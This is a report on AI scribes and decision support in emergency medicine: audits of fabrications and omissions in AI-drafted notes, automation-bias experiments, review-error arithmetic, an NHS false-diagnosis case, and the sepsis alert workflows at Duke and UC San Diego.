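| Diagnosis left out (one product only) | 53 | 32 | The doctor said gastroenteritis, but the note had only the advice |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" became a specific date |
| Examinations that never took place | 42 | 13 | A telephone call produced examination findings |

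In one chest pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so in an emergency department that entry could stop a patient from getting it.

The invented examinations came from ten remote consultations and two of the three products. On one call the clinician said an examination wasn't possible, but the note's examination section recorded the patient's description of the rash as if the doctor had seen it. This matters for emergency departments because 30% of the visits in which Stanford's doctors used a scribe were by video.

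Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient record. A scribe built into a hospital's record system normally has the patient's name and sex, so the invented names matter less there. Even when invented identities and dates are not counted, 24.8% of the notes had a failure.

### How one instruction changes the error rate

Clinicians checked a small sample of the findings. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21 as genuine errors, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 she saw. However, the team had mixed in 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors too. Either the AI reviewers were very strict, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever is flagged.

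Fox and colleagues tested the effect of this strictness by having Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again under a different instruction. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same. The original instruction was to refute a candidate error if refuting it was at all defensible. The new one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

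| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the candidate errors | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same 115 notes had an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on what the reviewer had to count. Neither figure is the true rate, because there is no independent standard for what a note must contain.

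If a patient's penicillin allergy appears in the history but not under "Allergies", a nurse who checks that heading before giving an antibiotic won't find it. A strict reviewer could still say that nothing is missing, because the allergy is in the note. The team examined 40 suspected omissions that its strict reviewers had rejected and found that in ten of them the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. The lenient standard seems closer to what an emergency department needs for allergies, although it also picks up many trivial cases.

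The review standard also affects which kind of error looks most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, but only 23.1% in this one. The strict panel had upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Reviewers can check whether a drug in the note appears in the transcript, but they have to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that scribes rarely leave things out. A hospital that gets an error rate from a supplier should ask who counted the errors, what they were asked to count, and whether a fact in the wrong section counted as an error.

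### Physicians who rated their own notes

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a pilot in outpatient clinics at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of its drafts. They found omissions in 18.0% of the rated drafts, fabrications in 11.5% and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. Fox and colleagues found omissions in a similar share of notes (15.4%), but the two studies' methods differ so much that the agreement could be chance.

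The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Most errors scored between 1 and 3. In one error rated 2, a draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when the patient's spouse took it. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One of these drafts wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, one included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

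The supplier could provide editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Many of the unchanged notes may have been read and needed no edits, since the physicians had found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. The share of words changed is also a poor measure of an edit's importance, because correcting a tenfold dose error changes far fewer words than rewriting a clumsy paragraph.

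The 18% figure for omissions is probably too low. The physicians rated their notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't report a missing fact that they had also forgotten.

### What emergency departments have measured

Use of AI scribes in emergency departments is still uneven. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Adoption and Documentation Time in the Emergency Department* (2026), the same team reported that 35 of 92 senior physicians at Stanford used the scribe in the first eight months, in 11.2% of eligible visits. Over 13 months and 10,344 visits, the share was 18.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the scribe saved 72.6 seconds of documentation time per visit during the shift and added 9.1 seconds after it.

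Stanford's doctors chose when to use the scribe, and they used it more for younger and less ill patients. The study also left out the resuscitation area and every visit with a handover between doctors. Those exclusions make the time comparison cleaner, but they remove the visits where a missing fact would probably cause the most harm.

Mass General Brigham's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) covers more than 198,000 visits. AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes saved 3.3, but physicians did not see more patients per hour with either. The AI notes were longer than notes written without a scribe, whereas Stanford's AI notes were 690 characters shorter. Length is a weak measure of quality, since a short note may be concise or incomplete.

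Emergency physicians have limited trust in AI scribes. *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* (Berlyand, 2026) surveyed 14 doctors at four emergency departments. Most were satisfied with the AI scribe, and none preferred to write notes alone. But only six of the 14 trusted its notes to be accurate, while six of the eight who had worked with human scribes trusted the human scribes' notes. Three of 13 found the AI scribe helpful for the physical examination. One doctor complained of problems with noise, elderly patients and people who nod instead of answering.

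None of these studies counted errors, and no published study appears to have done so for notes from live emergency visits. The closest is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department* (Morey, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic pilot in which two blinded physicians rated the quality of charts by five early adopters. According to a summary from the University of Maryland, AI and human scribes did about equally well for adults, and human scribes did somewhat better for children.

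BestBETs' *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine* also describes a simulation in which 16 participants edited AI notes from scripted cases. They left 69% of the note sections unchanged, but those sections may still have contained errors that the participants missed.

### Notes written by people

Notes written by people are a flawed baseline too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omission as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Palm and others, all with ties to a scribe supplier, in which reviewers found fabrications in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. If a fifth of physicians' notes contain something invented, AI scribes compare less badly with physicians than their critics assume. It is also possible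 that the reviewers defined fabrication very broadly.

The strongest result in favour of human note-writers comes from the Veterans Health Administration, where 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five primary care visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). But those clinicians were working from a recording, with no other patients waiting. The rating scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study that used the original version to rate 220 emergency department notes twice each, and the two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Using 30 raters averages out some of that noise.

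In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no critical safety risks in AI notes for handovers from the emergency department to a ward, but rated them lower for patient safety than physicians' notes (4.06 versus 4.50 out of 5). In the trial by Song and colleagues, by contrast, physicians wrote slightly better discharge notes with an AI draft than without one.

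These studies differ in task, model and scoring, so their results can't be combined into a single answer. It is reasonable to expect a current AI draft to be roughly as error-prone as a busy doctor's note, but with different errors. A tired doctor may write too little about an examination she performed, but she is much less likely to describe one she couldn't have performed.

### A missing anticoagulant

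In this invented example, the 70-year-old woman with diabetes also takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood clot less easily), for an irregular heartbeat. At nine in the evening her daughter lists the medicines: metformin, a water tablet and "the blood thinner". A monitor alarm sounds over the last two words, and the draft note lists only metformin and a water tablet.

Everything in the AI-written draft is true, but it leaves out the blood thinner that the patient's daughter mentioned. The doctor heard her and already knows about the drug, so he doesn't notice the omission when he reads the note at midnight, after six other patients, and he signs it.

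At seven in the morning, a language model summarizes the signed note for the next doctor. The summary is faithful to the note and lists its two medicines, so the doctor doesn't know that the woman also takes an anticoagulant. If the woman is still confused, the doctor should consider bleeding in the brain, and the anticoagulant would make this more urgent. But the woman seems better and goes home with a discharge letter that lists the same two medicines.

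Two days later she falls and hits her head. An ambulance takes her to another hospital that can see her record, and an AI tool there summarises it. The note, the handover and the letter all omit her anticoagulant, and the summary reads "no anticoagulants". The omission has become a fabrication, because nobody recorded that she takes none. A doctor who checks will find three documents that seem to support the summary, although all three omissions stem from one alarm. If the doctor relies on them, she may wait longer for a head scan than she should.

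| Document | What it contains | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe's draft | Two medicines | The doctor's memory, the daughter, pharmacy records |
| Handover summary | The same two | The daughter, pharmacy records |
| Discharge letter | The same two | The patient or daughter reading it, pharmacy records |
| Later summary | "No anticoagulants" | Pharmacy records, the tablets in her bag |

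The pharmacy records are useful at every stage because they don't depend on what the microphone picked up. Comparing the later summary with the earlier notes wouldn't help, since both contain the same mistake.

Errors also spread like this without AI. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. Language models add some new ways for errors to spread. In the San Francisco study, GPT-4 twice reported a provisional plan as the final one. Golchini and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-4o attributed past events to the current visit, so they gave it worked examples.

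### Why omissions are harder to see, and what to check first

A doctor reviewing an AI-written note can check a fabricated sentence because it is there to read. If the note describes a normal abdomen, she can ask herself whshe examined it. But if the note omits an anticoagulant the patient takes, nothing on the page reminds her of it, and she has to think of it herself.

Checking for omissions also takes more reading than checking for fabrications. In the San Francisco study, the typical doctor's note had about 800 words and GPT-4's summary had 235. A reviewer can look for fabrications by searching the note for each claim in the summary. To look for omissions, she has to read the whole note and decide what mattered, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. Fox and colleagues report that AI checkers also detect added content far better than missing content.

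Staff won't check every line on a busy shift. The list below adapts the advice of Fox and colleagues and adds the places where the San Francisco errors were concentrated. The order reflects a judgement about how much harm each kind of error could do in an emergency department.

| Check first | Question | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, especially anticoagulants and insulin | Is one missing, or is a dose wrong? | Pharmacy records, the patient or a relative |
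| Allergies | Did anybody establish this, including "none known"? | The patient, earlier records |
| Examination | Did somebody do each part, and are the abnormal findings there? | The examining doctor's memory |
| Diagnosis and results | Are the working diagnosis and the scan results in the note? | The results screen |
| Plan | Did each test, prescription and appointment listed as done really happen? | The orders |
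| Name and sex | Do they match the patient? | The wristband |

The second row includes "none known" because it looks harmless. In the video study of medication histories, one scribe record listed a prawn allergy as "no known allergies".

A doctor will probably catch more omissions by thinking of the three or four facts that would change this patient's treatment before opening the draft, then looking for them in the text. For the woman with diabetes, those might be the anticoagulant, the sudden confusion and the drug allergy her daughter mentioned. The doctor can also read the medicines back to the family while the scribe is still recording. The software may then pick up "apixaban" if it missed the word the first time, and the daughter can say if a medicine is missing.

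## Experiments in which clinicians check wrong AI output

To measure how well clinicians catch AI errors, researchers show them a mix of correct and deliberately wrong AI output and count how many of the errors they miss. In the experiments so far, clinicians missed many of them, even very experienced readers and doctors who had taken a course on AI. Clinicians may still do better with AI than without it, and for some tasks there is strong evidence that they do.

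### Following wrong advice and waiting for a prompt

Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes two forms of automation bias: following wrong advice and failing to act when the system gives no prompt. A triage nurse shows the first if she thinks the 70-year-old woman with diabetes belongs at level 2 but assigns level 3 because the software suggests it. She shows the second if she skips a repeat set of vital signs because no sepsis alert has fired.

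Emergency staff have worked for decades with electrocardiogram machines that print their own interpretation of the tracing. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of tracings that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and with anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding.

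Some conditions, all present in an emergency department at night, make clinicians more likely to accept wrong AI advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and everyone defers more when the output is hard to verify. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, cite earlier research showing that people rely more on a system when it seems reliable, when they are short of time, or when they have a lot to think about.

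Clinicians accept wrong AI output partly because they trust advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

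The best-known experiment on the first form is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

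| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, and experience made a visible difference only when it was wrong. A manager who checked their work only on cases the AI got right therefore could not tell who would catch its mistakes. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that the AI had labelled wrongly. The inexperienced ones were particularly likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

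Dratsch and colleagues compared readings of images with right and wrong suggestions, but nobody read the images without a suggestion. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore includes any benefit from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 20.

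Sánchez also points out that a 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The size of the effect in practice is therefore unknown. It could be smaller, because radiologists take more care with real patients. But frequent errors give radiologists more chances to learn that a system is unreliable, so a rare error might be harder to catch.

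The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported Dratsch's suggestions for reducing the bias, which include displaying the AI's probability for each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure users feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment didn't test any of these.

### Cancers that the AI did not flag

The second form is harder to study because the researcher has to find out why a reader did nothing. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

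Unlike the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, these readers also worked without AI, so the 32-point drop directly estimates how much the AI worsened their performance on those cases. It covers only the AI's misses, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of them. The figure is also imprecise because there were only ten readers.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers fixing their gaze less often and for less time on the cancers the AI had not flagged. The loss therefore seems to have come from looking less, rather than from weighing the evidence and siding with the AI. Telling readers to be sceptical of AI advice may not help much with this, because the AI had not marked anything there for them to question.

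None of these readers worked in emergency care, but emergency doctors face the same situation when they open a chest X-ray on which software has drawn no boxes, or the record of a patient with no sepsis alert. Looking at the X-ray before switching on the software's marks should protect them from part of this effect.

### Doctors trained to expect mistakes

Hospitals often respond to automation bias with training. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable to this bias when they can choose whether to consult the AI. According to Sánchez, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases. One group could consult unmodified suggestions from a language model, while the other group's suggestions contained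 deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify*, specifies that the graders would not know which group a doctor was in.

The doctors given faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that they scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors given unmodified advice, and that their first-choice diagnoses were 18.3 points less accurate. It describes the overall loss as a 14-point reduction "from AI exposure", but the scores it gives differ by only 11.6 points (the 14 may be an adjusted figure). Both groups received AI advice, so the trial can't show the effect of AI exposure itself.

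The average also understates the gap between the two groups on the cases with planted errors, because three of the six cases had none. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 23 points.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether training helps. Untrained doctors might have done worse. But a hospital can't treat a completed course as proof that its staff will catch errors.

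*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold. If accuracy started at 79%, close to the human average in a related study by the same group, that increase would bring it to about 97%. Incorrect advice significantly reduced accuracy. More experienced staff did better.

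Biro and colleagues tested a task closer to signing a note. They planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked primary care doctors to review the drafts before sending them. The doctors missed many of the errors. Like a discharge note, a draft reply is fluent, complete and ready to send, so approving it is the quickest way to finish the task.

### Explanations have helped less than expected

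There is only weak evidence that displaying an AI's reasons helps reviewers spot the bad ones. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction, their accuracy was 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

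That experiment measured accuracy over all the scans, so the map might still have helped on the few that the AI got wrong. In a more direct test, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the output of deliberately biased AI models. Image-based explanations did not reliably help the clinicians recognise the bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

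One technical reason, which Sánchez notes, is that most explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Even a faithful explanation, like the reasons the Yale triage tool displays, covers only what staff have entered.

Sánchez offers a plausible hypothesis about when checking works, which he says is untested. In mammography and colonoscopy, the AI marks a spot that the doctor can inspect in seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If he is right, a chart summary that links each statement to its source note should be safer than one that adds a paragraph of justification, because a doctor can see in a few seconds whether the note lists an anticoagulant that the summary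 mentions.

### Where AI makes the reader better

The planted-error experiments focus on cases where AI does harm, but a hospital also has to count the cases where it helps. For screening mammograms, the overall balance is favourable. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. These results don't contradict those of Dratsch and colleagues, because a reader who is badly misled whenever the AI is wrong can still find more cancers over a year if the AI is seldom wrong.

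There is less evidence from emergency care, but it is encouraging. Sánchez also summarises a trial at four stroke centres in which software detected blocked arteries on brain scans and a messaging system alerted the team. Doctors began removing the clots about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

Cırıl and colleagues studied 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. About half were general practitioners, and the rest were emergency medicine residents and specialists. Each doctor read 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A small pneumothorax is easy to miss and can become life-threatening. The doctors first said whether they saw one, then viewed the same image with the AI's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

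In the five subtle cases, the specialists recognised the pneumothorax 62.6% of the time on their own. Including the times they missed it at first but would order a scan after seeing the AI's marks, the figure rose to 92.1%. For all the doctors together, it rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. Doctors answered 339 times that a subtle case showed no pneumothorax, and in 211 of those instances they ordered a scan after seeing the AI's mark.

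The gain is probably real, but several features of the study enlarge it. Every AI output was correct, so none could mislead the doctors. The second measure adds new scan orders to the cases the doctors had already recognised, so it could only rise. In 30.2% of responses, the two answers were inconsistent. For example, a doctor might see a pneumothorax and then answer that the AI had led them to decide against a CT. Excluding these responses reduced the increase in scan orders for subtle cases from 35.2 to 18.6 percentage points.

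The order of the questions is worth copying because each doctor committed to an answer before seeing the AI's marks. The marks could then lead the doctor to add a finding, but couldn't stop the doctor from looking for one.

It is less certain that AI helps with open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody had planted errors in GPT-4's answers, so the doctors' problem was mostly that they gained little from good advice, the opposite of automation bias. The trial didn't measure why, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that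 contradicted their first impression.

GPT-4 is now old, and the simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which the model modestly improved doctors' performance. But better models may not solve the problem, because doctors can ignore better suggestions just as easily.

### How much error a check removes

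A reviewer can go wrong in two ways, by accepting wrong output or by overruling output that was right. Both belong in the calculation.

Remaining error = (AI wrong × error accepted) + (AI right × correct advice wrongly overruled)

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer accepts 60% of its errors and overrules 2% of its correct advice. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

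| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 60 end wrong | 40 end right | 100 |
| AI right | 882 end right | 18 end wrong | 900 |

Without review, 100 cases would end wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of these errors but introduces 18 new ones, which leaves 78 wrong cases (7.8%), about a fifth fewer. The formula also optimistically assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one.

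Changing one number at a time shows what matters, with 2% of correct advice overruled throughout.

| AI wrong | Errors accepted | Cases that end wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 60% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 60% | 3.2% |

A reviewer who accepts 80% of the AI's errors, roughly the share that the inexperienced radiologists got wrong in Dratsch's experiment, barely lowers the overall error rate. Halving the share of errors that the reviewer accepts lowers it as much as halving the AI's own error rate. In the last row, where the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, review leaves 3.2% wrong, so by this count it does more harm than good.

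The error count treats under-triage and over-triage as equally harmful. Reviewing an accurate tool can therefore be worthwhile even when it raises the count, as long as most wrong overrulings are on the cautious side.

Whether a 7.8% error rate is good depends on how often clinicians alone would be wrong. In the study by Cırıl and colleagues, emergency specialists working unaided were wrong 8.1% of the time, and all the doctors together 13.7%, excluding "not sure" answers. If AI with review had a 7.8% error rate on the same X-rays, it would barely help the specialists but would help the average doctor in that study a great deal. In the Californian data, nurses' triage levels were wrong in 32.2% of visits by a harsh standard, so a triage tool that was wrong in 10% by the same standard would be a large improvement. For a task in which clinicians alone are wrong 5% of the time, the same tool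 with the same review would make care worse.

Clinicians' unaided performance may also change after AI is introduced. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, using AI could slowly weaken clinicians' ability to catch its errors.

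### How accurate an AI has to be for nurses

Tajima reverses this calculation to find how accurate an AI must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen limit. In his main model, the error rate is the chance that the nurse follows the AI multiplied by the chance that the AI is wrong. This assumes that a nurse who doesn't follow the AI is always right. Reliance on the AI rises with its accuracy and the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. The table gives the minimum AI accuracy for three limits.

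| Nurse and task | Error below 5% | Error below 10% | Error below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Ten years, complex task | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| No experience, simple task | 92.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The model predicts that novices on complex tasks follow a 90%-accurate AI about 94% of the time. They would therefore correct very few of its errors, and the final error rate would be close to the AI's own. The required accuracy of 89.4% follows almost directly from this.

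A second version of the model no longer assumes that the nurse is always right on her own. Her error rate is R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p), where R is the chance that she follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and p is her own accuracy without it. A novice who follows a 90%-accurate AI 94% of the time and is right 80% of the time without it has an error rate of 0.94 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.20, or 10.6%. If she followed the AI only half the time, she would be wrong in 15% of cases. Being more sceptical doesn't by itself reduce errors if she is as likely to reject good advice as bad.

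Rejecting the wrong advice in particular is what helps. In Tajima's model, halving the share of wrong recommendations that novices follow on complex tasks lowers the accuracy the AI needs for an error rate below 20% from 78% to 52%. This effect is larger than that of any difference in experience in his table.

The exact thresholds deserve little confidence. Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to three online experiments in which 3,502 laypeople, rather than ward nurses, predicted whether speed-daters would want to meet again. He acknowledges that he chose the effects of experience and task complexity on theoretical grounds. The experiments also measured agreement with the AI, and two people guessing at random in a yes-or-no task agree half the time, so his reliance figures are probably too high. For the same reason, nurses' agreement rates at the Yale departments couldn't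 show who was deferring to the AI.

Participants in those experiments hardly adjusted to a large difference in the AI's accuracy, and this seems likely to carry over to triage. They agreed with the AI in 64.2% of cases when it was right 50% of the time, and in 66.4% when it was right 80% of the time. Nurses know far more about triage than laypeople know about strangers' dates, but a nurse who sees only her own patients would also find it hard to judge how accurate a tool is.

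### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

A real case, from general practice rather than an emergency department, shows that a check can fail in a way the formula leaves out. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked at his record together and found AI-generated summaries.

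The diabetes first appeared in a summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool that helps practices process incoming documents. The summary dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It recorded chest pain and breathlessness, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes, and a list of medicines with doses. The source document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

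The practice did have human review. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff who summarises medical documents noticed the error and began correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The representative called it a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries.

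Both descriptions are fair, but the second is more useful for preventing the next case. The summary counts as an accepted error in the arithmetic above, but the reviewer had rejected it, so better training in spotting fabrications would have changed nothing. The software could have helped by discarding the original draft once the reviewer started to correct it, or by asking for confirmation before filing the unedited version. Interruptions are at least as common in an emergency department, where a doctor may leave a half-corrected discharge note to treat a patient who has stopped breathing.

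The false entry came to light after it was filed only because the patient could tell the nurse that he wasn't diabetic. If an ambulance had brought the same man to an emergency department unconscious, staff would have found diabetes, heart disease and a plausible list of medicines in his record. A finger-prick test would have shown his current blood sugar, and pharmacy records could have shown that nobody had ever dispensed the medicines.

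## Two sepsis alert systems with human review built in: Duke and UC San Diego

The London practice had a person checking the AI's summaries, but the false diagnosis still wasn't caught. Whether a check works depends on who does it, what else that person is doing, and what has to happen before the case is closed. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina and UC San Diego Health decided much of this before they switched on their sepsis alerts. At Duke, a nurse from outside the emergency department reviews each flagged patient and phones the doctor. In San Diego, the alert goes to the patient's own nurse, and the system can leave a patient unscored if their data are too unlike the data the model was trained on.

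### From a coloured card to a phone call

Duke's earlier alerts for deteriorating patients had caused alert fatigue without improving outcomes, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). The hospital therefore gave its new system, Sepsis Watch, to the rapid response team, a group of intensive care nurses who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. From November 2018, one nurse on each 12-hour shift carried a tablet that showed the emergency department's patients, then handed it to the next nurse.

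Each patient appears as a coloured card. A black card means the patient already meets the hospital's sepsis criteria, which the software checks every five minutes. A red card means the patient doesn't meet them yet, but a model, updated hourly, predicts a high risk of doing so within four hours. Orange and yellow cards mean medium and low risk.

1. The nurse opens the chart of each patient with a black or red card. She reads the main complaint, medical history, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and, above all, the emergency staff's notes.
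2. She phones the emergency physician responsible for the patient.
3. The physician decides whether sepsis is likely. The nurse moves the patient to the treatment list only after the physician has confirmed it.
4. For a confirmed case, the nurse writes a "significant event note" in the patient's record, so that the ward doctor can see which tests and treatments are outstanding. She moves other patients to a list for monitoring or a list of those who need no further evaluation.
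5. She tracks the treatment bundle, the set of tests and treatments that are due within three and six hours, and calls the bedside nurse if something is missing.

The event note is for confirmed cases. If the physician dismissed a warning, the only record may be a short comment in the app, where the ward doctor is unlikely to look.

Duke changed the system after launch. The first version had a 12-hour snooze that took a patient off the screen, and the second kept all patients visible. Rapid response nurses had also been calling a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. They now call the bedside nurse directly.

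### What a reviewer outside the team gains and loses

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians. The physicians said they were more likely to ignore pop-up alerts, but that a call from a colleague got their attention at once. The outside nurse also gets far more practice. Duke's system flagged about 21 patients on an average day, and one nurse per shift reviewed them. In San Diego, each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, too few to learn when the model tends to be wrong.

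But the outside nurse has only the chart. One nurse explained why she doesn't argue when a physician isn't worried: "I'm looking at a computer screen. I don't actually see the patients themselves." If the 70-year-old woman with diabetes has grey, sweaty skin and nobody has written it down, the nurse can't know. Some nurses didn't feel confident enough to call until more information reached the chart, which used up some of the time gained by the early warning. Reaching a physician who was resuscitating somebody could take another hour or two. Physicians also asked why the model had flagged a patient who didn't look septic, and the nurses couldn't tell them.

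Physicians learned nothing new from some calls. One physician was sure that ordering blood cultures led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. That is plausible because Duke's model, like version 1 of Epic's, can react to the doctor's own orders. The physician added, however, that ordering cultures meant infection was possible, not that the case seemed worrying enough for full sepsis treatment. A call then could still change the treatment decision.

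The 15 interviewees were volunteers, and four had helped to develop the system, so they may have viewed it more favorably than the staff as a whole would. Their interviews are still useful for finding out how a review goes wrong. In response to them, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call when the physician has clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

### Good rankings in Ohio, thin evidence on patients

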